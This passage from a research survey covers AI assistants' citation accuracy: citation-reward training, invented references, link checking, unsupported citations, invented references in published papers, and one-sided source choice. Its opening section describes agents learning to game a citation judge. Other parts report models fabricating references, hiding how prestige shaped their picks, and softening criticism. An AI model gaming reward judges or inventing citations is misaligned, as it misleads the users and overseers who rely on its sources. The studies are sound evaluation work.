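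### Training that rewards citations

Developers often train search agents by rewarding correct final answers. This doesn't seem to improve how the agents rely on sources. Khan and Bhuyan compared three agents trained this way with the model they all started from, giving each the same five passages. Two were about as easy to mislead with pasted words as the original model, and one was slightly easier to mislead. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so any effect of training was probably small.

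Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, added a reward for citations. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who trained a model to ask questions.) Their method, which Zhang, Lv and colleagues presented in July at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, uses questions that require a chain of facts. An invented example would be: "A novelist from a Baltic port won a prize in the year her brother founded a museum. Which museum?" An agent could guess the museum from a single clue, and a reward for correct answers alone wouldn't notice. The citation reward works like this:

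1. Before training, a language model breaks the question into single facts, such as the novelist's birthplace and the year of her prize.
2. The agent searches and gives an answer with an explanation and citations.
3. A judge model checks whether the explanation names each person, place or thing that the question left unnamed.
4. The judge checks whether the cited pages support each fact. The program looks at no more than 20 pages, so that the agent can't win by citing everything.
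5. The program discards any fact that doesn't connect to the final answer, either directly or through other supported facts. The share that remains is the citation score.

A wrong answer gets no reward. A correct answer gets 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how its citation score compares with the best attempt at the same question. If the agent names the right museum but supports half as many facts as the best attempt, it gets 0.85.

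Zhang, Lv and colleagues trained models of two sizes with a citation reward. Across four tests of difficult searches, the smaller model scored an average of 5.1 points higher than the same model trained on answers alone, and the larger one 2.6 points higher. When the models had room to read twice as much text as in training, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points. On a set of questions that broke down into about ten facts each, the larger model's cited pages supported 6.2 facts per question before this training. Training on answers alone lowered that number to 5.3 because the model learned to take shortcuts, while training with the citation reward raised it to 6.6.

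The improvement in answers is the stronger result, because another model graded them against known solutions, and an agent can't raise that score by tailoring its citations to the citation judge. The count of supported facts is less independent, since it uses the same kind of check that the agent was trained on. Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared 164 of the judge's decisions with their own and found 95.1% correct, but the decisions came from only ten runs, all by a model that hadn't yet been through this training and so hadn't been rewarded for exploiting the judge's weak points.

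A judge's random mistakes mostly add noise, but if it makes the same mistake every time, the agent earns a reward whenever it triggers that mistake, and training makes it do so more often. Zhang, Lv and colleagues saw a version of this when they left out the connection check. The agent learned to find people and places that fitted single facts but had nothing to do with its answer, and the smaller model's average score fell from 36.6 to 31.9. When they gave the citation reward to wrong answers too, the score was 27.1, worse than with no citation reward.

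A judge that gives higher scores to pages containing the same words as the claim would train agents to do what the pasted-words test was designed to expose. A judge that uses *DEEPRUBRIC*'s definition of full support would train them to treat mostly right as good enough. *DEEPRUBRIC* also bases 40% of the citation reward on structure, so neatly formatted citations that support nothing could still earn 0.4 out of 1. An agent could raise its recall under *DR Tulu*'s formula by adding sentences too vague to need a source.

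Developers can limit the damage by keeping a second judge out of training. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's don't, the agent is probably learning to raise the first judge's scores without improving its citations. People would still need to check a sample of the citations against their sources, in case the two judges share a weakness. Even a judge that assessed support perfectly wouldn't reward source reliance, since a citation found after the answer was written scores as well as one the model used to write it. Khan and Bhuyan want developers to measure reliance separately and make it part of the reward.

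## Citation accuracy with and without retrieval

Researchers have checked citations from dozens of AI models. The share of invented references ranged from almost none to nearly all, largely because the studies tested different things. A model that cites from memory often names papers that don't exist. A model with search rarely does this, but it may cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

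### References from memory

In a 2023 paper, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, write short literature reviews on 42 topics, and checked all 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, a drop that suggested better models might solve the problem.

Asai and colleagues, who built OpenScholar, got much worse results from a newer model. They asked GPT-4o literature questions without letting it search, had it list the papers it cited, and checked whether those titles existed. It cited between five and six papers per answer, of which 78.7% didn't exist in computer science and 94.8% didn't in biomedicine. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 78% to 90%, as does Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the press release for the version published in *Nature*.) For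 the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 92.1% and 97.6%, respectively. Judging by their abstracts, even the real papers mostly failed to support the answers, so GPT-4o's citation F1 on the computer science questions was 0.1 out of 100.

Naser ran a larger audit of ten models, most of them small or open, without giving them search. Each model supplied references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine, and artificial intelligence. A program looked for all 69,557 references in three databases of scholarly papers. It found no good match for 11.4% of GPT-5-mini's references, the lowest rate of the ten, and 56.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, the highest. The rate across all ten models was 42%.

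### Why the rates differ so much

One reason is how recent the papers are. Models cite famous papers most accurately, and few documents mention a paper that came out last year. Naser asked for "recent and influential" references in some prompts and "seminal and foundational" ones in others, and all ten models did worse on the recent ones. The paper reports failure rates of 74.1% for the recent references and 55.0% for the seminal ones. Both are well above the 42% for all references together, and the paper's other figures don't explain the discrepancy, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

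How often a model invents references depends on the topic. Naser describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Another study found rates above 80% when the prompts concerned lower-income countries. People may therefore get the least reliable references on the topics where they most need help finding sources.

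Asking for references also affects the rate. Naser put the same topics to the models without asking for references, and the program found no formal citation in any of the 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that the request to cite causes models to invent citations. That may be right, but it doesn't help someone who needs references. The number of references a model gives may matter too. GPT-5-mini supplied fewer than half as many as most of the other models, and a model that stops when it has no more real papers to cite will invent fewer.

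The studies define an invented reference differently. Asai and colleagues checked only whether the title existed. Naser's program scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and the headline rates count any score below 80 as a failure. A real paper with a garbled title and the wrong year could therefore count as invented. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for a sample of the references. It classified 71 of 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79 as real, along with 8 of 75 that had scored lower. The true rates of invention are therefore somewhat lower than the headline rates.

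Newer models aren't always better. GPT-5-mini failed far less often than the older GPT-4o-mini (11.4% against 45.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more often than Claude Haiku 3.5 (56.8% against 48.8%). Larger models did better than smaller ones in the two families where Naser could compare them.

Asking several models, or one model several times, can help identify real works. When at least three of the ten models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, and when one model named a work in at least two of three attempts, it was real 88.9% of the time. But agreement favours famous papers, so three models probably wouldn't all name a small recent trial of turmeric.

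### Links from assistants that search

A model with a search engine can copy a web address from its results, so it shouldn't need to invent one. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether this is so on more than 200,000 links. Their program worked in three steps:

1. It requested each page. If the page loaded, the link passed.
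2. If the request failed, the program counted the link as one that doesn't open. It made an exception for sites that refused access, because publishers often block automated requests for pages that a person could read.
3. It looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and had since gone. If it had none, the link counted as invented.

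In the main comparison, ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, answered the same 100 research questions and produced about 23,000 distinct links. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links didn't open, and between 3% and 13% had apparently never existed. The rate of invented links was lowest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search (3.0%) and highest for Google's deep research agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro (13.3%).

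Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because the program counted blocked pages as real. But the archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented. The reported rates could therefore be too high or too low.

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems that ran a simpler search. This doesn't show that deep research causes the problem, because Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's Deep Research invented only 3.5%, less than most of the simpler systems. Most of the OpenAI agent's dead links led to pages that had once existed, so it had probably found them in an outdated index. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suggest that those models may have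 composed addresses instead of copying them, but the researchers had no access to the software, and each model supplied only about 300 to 400 links.

A second test used 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. In it, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links didn't open, compared with 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

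Most of these errors are easy to correct. Rao and colleagues gave three models their check as a small program called urlhealth and let them test and replace their own links. On 435 questions, the share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By another count in the same paper, 1.8% of the links in GPT-5.1's answers were still invented, so the remaining error may be slightly larger, but the improvement is big either way. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked requests. When the researchers opened a sample of those in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

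The link-checking tool helps only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, ran the check but kept proposing links that had already failed, sometimes for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. Even a capable model could replace a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim, and the check wouldn't detect the problem.

### Getting the reference right

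An assistant can find a real paper and still cite it with the wrong year, journal or authors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search switched on. They gave the models the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for a full bibliographic record of each. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the records were correct in every detail. Some records had one wrong detail, such as a page number. In others, the author, title and journal were all wrong because the model had described a different paper.

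Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for famous older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that the models rely on memory even when they can search. Search engines may also be slow to list new papers. GPT-5's training ended before any of the recent artificial intelligence papers came out, so memory can't explain why it got 59.7% of the details right for those from 2025 but only 34.6% for those from 2026. Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, readers should check references to new papers more carefully than references to old ones.

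Here too, much of the improvement came from an ordinary program, which fetched the official record for each paper so that the model could revise its own version to match. The share of fully correct records rose to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right. That figure was 4.8% when the models had to search and correct in a single step.

Developers can also restrict what an assistant may cite. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant from October 2026 that answers from a laboratory's own collection of papers. In the developers' own test with 300 references to papers that don't exist, it never produced an invented citation to the collection. Zero out of 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, but it is still a good result for a system that can run on a single consumer graphics card. Checking a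 citation against a fixed list of papers is much easier than checking it against the whole web.

### Whether the sources support the claims

Some librarians teach people to check that a reference exists, and most search-equipped assistants now pass that test. Checking whether the reference supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to read both.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as deep research agents on questions drawn from a set of 130. A program paired each sentence in the reports with its citation, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A judge model then assessed whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to adjust its instructions.

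For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate at 76.8%, and GPT-5 Mini had the lowest at 38.9%. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, below GPT-5.2 at 58.8%, even though all of GPT-5.4's links worked. The three open models mostly failed to produce a cited report.

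The test was strict in at least two ways. If a paragraph's only citation came at the end, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it. Writers often cite this way, but the citation may have been meant for the last sentence only. The judge also marked uncertain cases as failures. The topic check read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. It is unclear from the description whether the fact check had the same limit, but if it did, a fact further down the page would have counted as missing. The absolute rates may therefore be too low, though these features seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini.

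Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching two of the models could do. With a limit of 2 tool calls (searches or page fetches), sources supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's cited facts. This fell to 45.9% with 10 calls and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic throughout. The abstract's "approximately 42%" is the average of the two models' declines, in percentage points.

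They suggest that the models lose track of which fact came from which page when there are too many pages. This fits what Asai and colleagues saw when they gave a small model more than ten passages. But longer searches probably also lead to longer reports, with more specific claims and more sentences sharing a citation, which the rule about paragraphs would penalise. An agent that makes only two calls also has few pages to cite, so the first figure for each model may depend on a small number of citations. The result is a good reason not to assume that an agent is more reliable because it consulted more sources, but agents limited to two searches would miss most of the literature on almost any question.

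*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested three open models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, on biomedical questions that have no settled answer, such as whether drugs that help the brain clear waste could slow Alzheimer's disease. A model has to find its own evidence for such questions, whereas it may remember the usual paper to cite when the answer is known. The models could use ten biomedical databases and search tools for up to ten rounds, and Jeong checked the 4,863 citations they produced.

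Only 0.7% of the citations had an identifier that matched no record. An earlier version of the check gave a figure more than ten times as high because it counted a paper as missing whenever a database was too busy to respond. GLM-5.1 was the exception among the models, inventing about 15% of its identifiers, mostly registration numbers for clinical trials.

A judge model then assessed whether each real paper supported the claim, based on the paper's title and abstract. It classified 15.9% of the citations as pointing to the wrong paper. In one case, a model correctly reported that an mRNA vaccine was about 91% effective and named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine, an error that checking only whether the link worked would have missed.

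The 15.9% figure depends on the judge, GLM-5.1, which was also one of the models under test. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same citations and got 10.6%. Both judges ranked GLM-5.1's citations worst, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself. People without medical training checked a small sample and found fewer wrong papers than the judges did, and their agreement with the judges was only fair to moderate. No medical expert has checked the results yet. At these rates, a report with thirty citations would have three to five wrong papers and probably no invented ones.

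The headline figure also leaves out citations that only partly support the claim. According to the main judge, 37.4% of the real citations supported their claims, 46.7% partly supported them and 15.9% didn't. If partial support counted as failure, these models would look about as bad as the weaker ones in Onweller and colleagues' study. Abstracts leave out so much that the judge would probably rate some of the partial cases as full support if it read the whole paper. But when a judge read the full text of 149 papers, the share of citations that didn't support their claims was almost the same, at 16.1%.

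Jeong ran into the same problem when preparing the test. A language model had written a reference answer for each question. Almost all the papers it cited were real, but a judge found that about 74% of the citations didn't support the claims, so Jeong didn't use them to grade other models. Anyone who uses AI-written answers to build a citation test or train a model could easily miss this problem.

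### OpenScholar and human experts

According to Asai and colleagues, OpenScholar's citations are about as accurate as those of human experts. In automatic scoring on four sets of questions that each needed several papers, the version with a small trained model had a citation F1 between 42.8 and 56.8 out of 100, and the version using GPT-4o scored between 37.5 and 51.5. PaperQA2, an earlier research assistant, scored between 47.2 and 56.7. If experts would score about the same, then either they also leave many claims without proper support or the measure, which ignores citations in neighbouring sentences, is too strict.

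The OpenScholar paper's other comparison with experts gets more attention, but it measures which answers specialists prefer rather than citation accuracy. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 answers, spending about an hour on each, and 16 specialists compared these with the systems' answers. The specialists preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the experts' answers 70% of the time, OpenScholar with the small model 51% of the time, and GPT-4o without search 32% of the time. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts', but when GPT-4o shortened 50 of them to a similar length, the specialists still preferred them or rated them equal in 75% of cases.

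The specialists judged coverage, organisation, relevance and usefulness, and they spent about five minutes on each comparison, which isn't enough time to check a page of citations. In a sample of the reasons they gave, only 9% mentioned citations. The result shows that experts found the answers useful, but it's weak evidence about whether the sources supported those answers.

The table collects the main results. The rows use different measures and different questions, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean that system is better.

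| Study | Systems | Could they search? | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asai and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | Cited titles that don't exist | 78.7% in computer science, 94.8% in biomedicine |
| Naser | Ten models, from GPT-5-mini to Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | References without a close match in three databases | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Rao and colleagues | Ten systems, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Google's deep research agent | Yes | Links that don't open and have no archived copy | 3.0% to 13.3% |
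| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Records of named papers with every detail right | 50.9% |
| Jeong | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | Identifiers that lead to no paper | 0.7% |
| Jeong | The same three | Yes | Real papers that don't support the claim | 15.9% or 10.6%, depending on the judge |
| Onweller and colleagues | Eleven commercial models, from GPT-5 Mini to Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Cited facts that the page supports | 38.9% to 76.8% |

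### Invented references in published papers

All of these tests measure a model's output before anyone has checked it. Authors, editors and reviewers should catch many of the mistakes, so researchers have also begun to count how many are published.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three host preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and PubMed Central archives biomedical journal articles. A program searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because they contain typing errors or because no database lists the work. The researchers therefore used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted any failures above that rate as invented references.

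By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the increase came from papers with one or a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accept a model's suggestions without checking each one. Rates were higher in papers and fields whose writing showed more signs of AI use, though this is only a correlation.

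Existing checks caught few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't normally check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review.

A study in *The Lancet* found far fewer invented references than Zhao and colleagues estimated. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. In 2023 one biomedical paper in 2,828 had an invented reference, and by early 2026 one in 277 did. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is 8,140, about twice the *Lancet* total for all years. The methods probably account for much of the gap. Topaz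 and colleagues counted references they identified as fabricated, so they would have missed doubtful cases. Zhao and colleagues scaled up from a tenth of recent papers and estimated a total without deciding which references were invented, so anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate. The true number could be far from either, but both studies found a steep rise.

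Smaller studies of particular conferences found the same. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences in 2024 and 2025 on computational linguistics, a field whose researchers study language models. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference, and half of those were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. One of the invented references credited well-known scholars in the field with a paper they had not written.

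These counts don't record which tools the authors used. Zhao and colleagues note that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out, and suggest that assistants with search may have contributed. But the rise could equally have come from more authors using models without search. Invented references kept increasing while search was becoming a standard feature, so the availability of search hasn't been enough to keep them out of papers.

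Invented references also make checking harder once they appear in published papers. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these match no real publication. Someone who looks up an invented reference may therefore find an entry for it, so opening the paper itself is a safer test than finding its title.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

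The best evidence comes from testing one model with and without retrieval on the same questions. On the computer science questions, GPT-4o's citation F1 rose from 0.1 out of 100 to 31.1 when Asai and colleagues gave it passages from real papers, and to 39.5 when they added the rest of OpenScholar's steps. The small OpenScholar model cited nearly ten papers per answer in computer science and invented none. Supplying real papers nearly eliminates citations to papers that don't exist. It also greatly improves how well the citations support the claims, but GPT-4o's best score was still less than half the maximum.

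Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a similar split across two studies. When citing from memory, it had the worst record in Naser's audit. With search, in Onweller and colleagues' study, 98.9% of its links worked and the linked pages supported 68.9% of its cited facts. The comparison is only rough because a working link and a matching reference are different measures.

An assistant also has to use its search tools. On a harder set of 525 questions, Jeong found that GLM-5.1 made no tool call in 65% of its answers and DeepSeek-V4 made none in 62%. In effect, both models answered those questions from memory alone. A note under each answer saying whether the assistant had searched would help the reader decide how carefully to check that the references exist.

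Accuracy also depends on how the system retrieves. Fischer and colleagues compared three ways of answering 199 questions about scientific papers. A model on its own got 38.7% right. It did worse when given only the five best-matching passages, as did each of the other models they tried. Many ready-made document search tools use this method. When the model could search repeatedly and read whole papers, it got 87.4% right. On Jeong's unsolved questions, by contrast, search made no clear difference to answer quality, even for GPT-5.5, which met the standard on 59.6% of the hardest questions with its tools and 55.6% without them. Search probably helps most when one paper contains the answer.

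None of these studies tested Elicit, Consensus, Scite or Scopus AI, which companies sell to researchers and libraries for this work. Asai and colleagues included the paid version of Perplexity but couldn't score its citations, because the product didn't show which passage each one referred to. The newest commercial models whose citations these studies checked, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, and companies have since released stronger ones. Newer models did unevenly in the tests above, so we can't assume that the problem has gone or that the old rates still apply. Nearly all the figures for support come from AI judges that no subject specialist has checked.

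A library considering one of these products can roughly estimate its citation accuracy. Staff could ask it their own patrons' questions, pick 50 citations at random, and check whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. If 40 of the 50 held up, the true rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. That estimate would be too imprecise to choose between two good products, but it would be enough to identify a bad one.

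## Which sources are chosen and which are left out

A report on turmeric could cite every source accurately and still mislead. Suppose an assistant describes eight trials in which turmeric capsules eased knee pain but omits five in which they did no better than a placebo. Someone who checked all eight citations would find nothing wrong.

### How librarians judge sources

The evaluation step in RUSA's 2023 behavioral guidelines covers a source's authority, coverage, accuracy, currency and bias. The guidelines also mention lateral reading, which means looking up what others have written about a source instead of studying only the source itself. Librarians can also reveal what is missing by explaining their search terms. A search for "turmeric" may miss papers that use only the name of its active compound, curcumin, and the man with the turmeric question won't know that unless the librarian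 mentions it.

The American Library Association's guidelines for business questions focus more on what might be missing. Librarians should offer other sources for comparison whenever they can, point out publication dates when the information goes out of date quickly, and warn people when newer information may exist elsewhere. A librarian can give this warning without having the newer source.

Applying these criteria still takes judgement. *Information Integrity in the Era of Fake News* (Rügenhagen, Beck and Sartorius, 2019) tested library guidelines for judging information and found that their usefulness depended on clear instructions, the weight of each criterion, and the context. A ten-year-old article may be fine for the history of turmeric but too old for a question about drug interactions.

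A librarian can keep her opinion of a controversial topic to herself, as RUSA asks, and still help someone see that a source is inaccurate.

### Whether models cite work that disagrees

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested whether models cite other work as critically as researchers do. They took 1,746 papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2025 and removed the sentences with citations, one at a time. For each of about 64,000 gaps, they gave a model the sentences on either side, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. They asked it to suggest as many real papers as the original sentence cited and write a new sentence citing them. The papers came out after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the missing sentences.

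A judge model then labelled every original and replacement sentence as supporting the paper's argument, contrasting with it, or only mentioning earlier work. In one case, the researchers had cited a study to show that language models fail to use an understanding of other minds when making decisions. GPT-5.1's replacement sentence cited a different study as evidence that models may have such an understanding.

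Of the researchers' own sentences, 19% were contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% for the six models (14% for GPT-5.1). When the original sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a contrasting replacement only 35% to 51% of the time.

To test whether search would help, Liu and colleagues used a smaller sample of 599 gaps, with about equal numbers of supporting, contrasting and mentioning originals. Contrasting sentences made up 33.4% of the originals, compared with 10.9% of GPT-5.1's sentences without search and 10.2% with live web search. Because the sample was chosen this way, the 33.4% doesn't show how often researchers usually cite critically, and a second researcher guessing from the same context would probably also have written fewer contrasting sentences. The comparison of 19% with 14% is therefore a fairer measure of how GPT-5.1 differs from people. The smaller sample is still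 a reasonable test of search, which made almost no difference. Showing GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract also made little difference.

Three people who labelled a small set of sentences also found fewer contrasting ones among GPT-5.1's versions (18% against 26%), so the judge's bias probably doesn't explain the result. However, "contrasting" included rival methods that a paper improves on as well as findings that contradict it. The study is good evidence that models tone down criticism in computational linguistics, but only indirect evidence that an assistant would leave out five negative trials of turmeric.

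### One-sided answers to debate questions

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested public AI search tools and deep research agents in August 2025. Besides scoring citations, they asked 168 questions based on ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies. The questions leaned one way, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if it had the highest of five confidence ratings.

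| Product | One-sided, ordinary search | One-sided, deep research | Overconfident, ordinary search | Overconfident, deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 83.4% | 63.1% | 81.6% | 5.6% |
| Microsoft's Bing and Copilot | 48.7% | 94.8% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| You.com | 51.6% | 63.1% | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 54.7% | 16.4% | 15.2% |

Deep research greatly reduced overconfidence in Perplexity and Microsoft's product, but nearly all of Microsoft's answers became one-sided. It barely changed GPT-5's overconfidence, which was already low with ordinary search. The older GPT-4.5 with search gave overconfident answers 70.7% of the time, so OpenAI's improvement seems to have come mostly from the newer model. ARI, a second You.com research mode, gave no one-sided answers. It listed about 199 sources per answer, which may make it hard to avoid including at least one opposing statement.

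The test requires only one opposing sentence, and most of these systems often failed it. Still, someone who asks why bottled water should be banned may want only the arguments for a ban, perhaps to prepare for a debate. A librarian would ask whether they did. GPT-5 also sorted the statements into for and against, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report no check of this sorting against human judgement, although they did check the confidence ratings.

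### The preference for famous papers

Three studies found that models prefer highly cited papers. In Naser's audit, the real papers named by ten models without search had median citation counts of 359 to 1,133, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the fields as a whole. In Liu and colleagues' test, the papers GPT-5.1 chose as supporting citations had about 3.6 times as many citations as the ones researchers had chosen. For contrasting citations, the six models in that test chose work that was 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the researchers' choices. The third study, an earlier experiment by Algaba and colleagues summarised in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), found that models preferred more recent work, so the evidence on age is mixed.

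Famous papers might answer the question better, so *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of prestige separately from content. The study gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten papers to choose from. It then swapped the authors, venues and citation counts between high- and low-prestige papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed 39.2% of their picks. GPT-5.4 changed the fewest (22.4%) and the small Llama 3.1 8B the most (63.2%).

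High-prestige papers received 52.1% of the picks with their own details but only 32.5% after the swap. The models ran on default settings, so some picks might have changed on a second run even without the swap, but chance variation wouldn't explain this drop. Inflating the details of one middling paper raised the share of picks going to middling papers only from 20.8% to 22.8%.

Librarians also consider authority, so an assistant isn't wrong to consider where a paper appeared. But the models were supposed to pick the paper that best answered the question, and their explanations didn't reliably show how they chose. A firm instruction to ignore prestige reduced the share of explanations that mentioned it from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of picks that changed fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder instruction made the three leading models slightly more sensitive to prestige.

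### Possible causes

Retrieval ranking is the easiest cause to identify. OpenScholar uses citation counts to help choose passages. Ai2's Asta searches through Semantic Scholar, which favours close title matches and highly cited, recent papers. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) points out that this ranking and any gaps in the database carry over to Asta. Developers may not need to rank this way. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) reports that adding citation counts or publication dates to a ranking based on meaning generally made it worse at finding the papers that review articles had cited. That experiment didn't measure whether contrary findings were more likely to be left out. Ranking can't be the whole explanation, because Naser's models favoured famous papers without any search.

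Models may also use search mainly to confirm what they already expect. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that when researchers removed from a search index every document that supported the right answer, all the models did worse with search than without it. The paper interprets this as a sign that models search for confirmation. But the test doesn't settle the matter, because a model that abandons a correct answer after reading unhelpful pages is clearly influenced by what it reads.

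The wording of the question seems to matter too. GPT-5's deep research agent gave mostly arguments for a ban when asked why we should ban bottled water, and mostly arguments against one when asked why we shouldn't. This is only one pair of answers, and the debate questions had no neutral versions. Asking each question in a favorable, an unfavorable and a neutral wording would show how much of the one-sidedness comes from the user.

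Training for agreeable answers is a plausible cause of the shortage of contrasting citations, but these studies haven't tested it. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree with users and avoid criticism, which researchers call sycophancy. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation. They also note that researchers criticise one another politely, and models may exaggerate that politeness. Comparing the same model before and after this training would help to separate the two explanations.

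Paywalls might hide part of the literature. Between 77% and 92% of the real papers named by the models in Naser's study were free to read, compared with 50% to 55% of papers in general. Those models weren't searching, so this probably reflects which papers were in their training text. Assistants with search also link to subscription publishers. In Rao and colleagues' larger test, 6.6% to 17.0% of each model's links led to sites that blocked automated requests, mostly academic publishers. But a link doesn't show that the assistant read more than the abstract. Paywalls also can't explain why 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, when the other two models linked there less than 1% of the time. Neither study varied the models' access to papers, so neither tested how paywalls affect what gets left out.

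### Librarians aren't neutral either

A library's collection already leaves sources out, because librarians choose what to buy. Under RUSA's 2025 competencies, they should keep their personal convictions out of these choices and make sure the collection broadly represents the community. The behavioural guidelines also assume that library workers have implicit biases, and call on them to reflect on those biases.

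Researchers have biases too. In Liu and colleagues' study, 7% to 10% of researchers' citations went to their own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% for any model. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers regularly cite papers for reasons other than topic, and concluded that their reference lists can't serve as the correct answer in tests of literature search. An assistant might therefore introduce a researcher to good work from outside her usual circle.

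Since perfect neutrality is too much to ask of a librarian or an assistant, a more reasonable standard is that people can see how the sources were selected and look beyond them. A librarian who explains her search terms and shares her screen makes that fairly easy, while a finished report with thirty citations doesn't.

Giving both sides equal space can also be an error. If forty good trials agree and two small ones don't, it would mislead the reader more than leaving out the two. *DeepTRACE*'s measure can't distinguish an answer that ignores good evidence from one that is one-sided because the evidence is one-sided. For a factual question, an assistant should report how the evidence divides and how strong each part is. For a question that depends partly on what people value, such as whether to ban bottled water, the assistant should include the main arguments on both sides unless the user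 asks for only one.

### What an assistant could do

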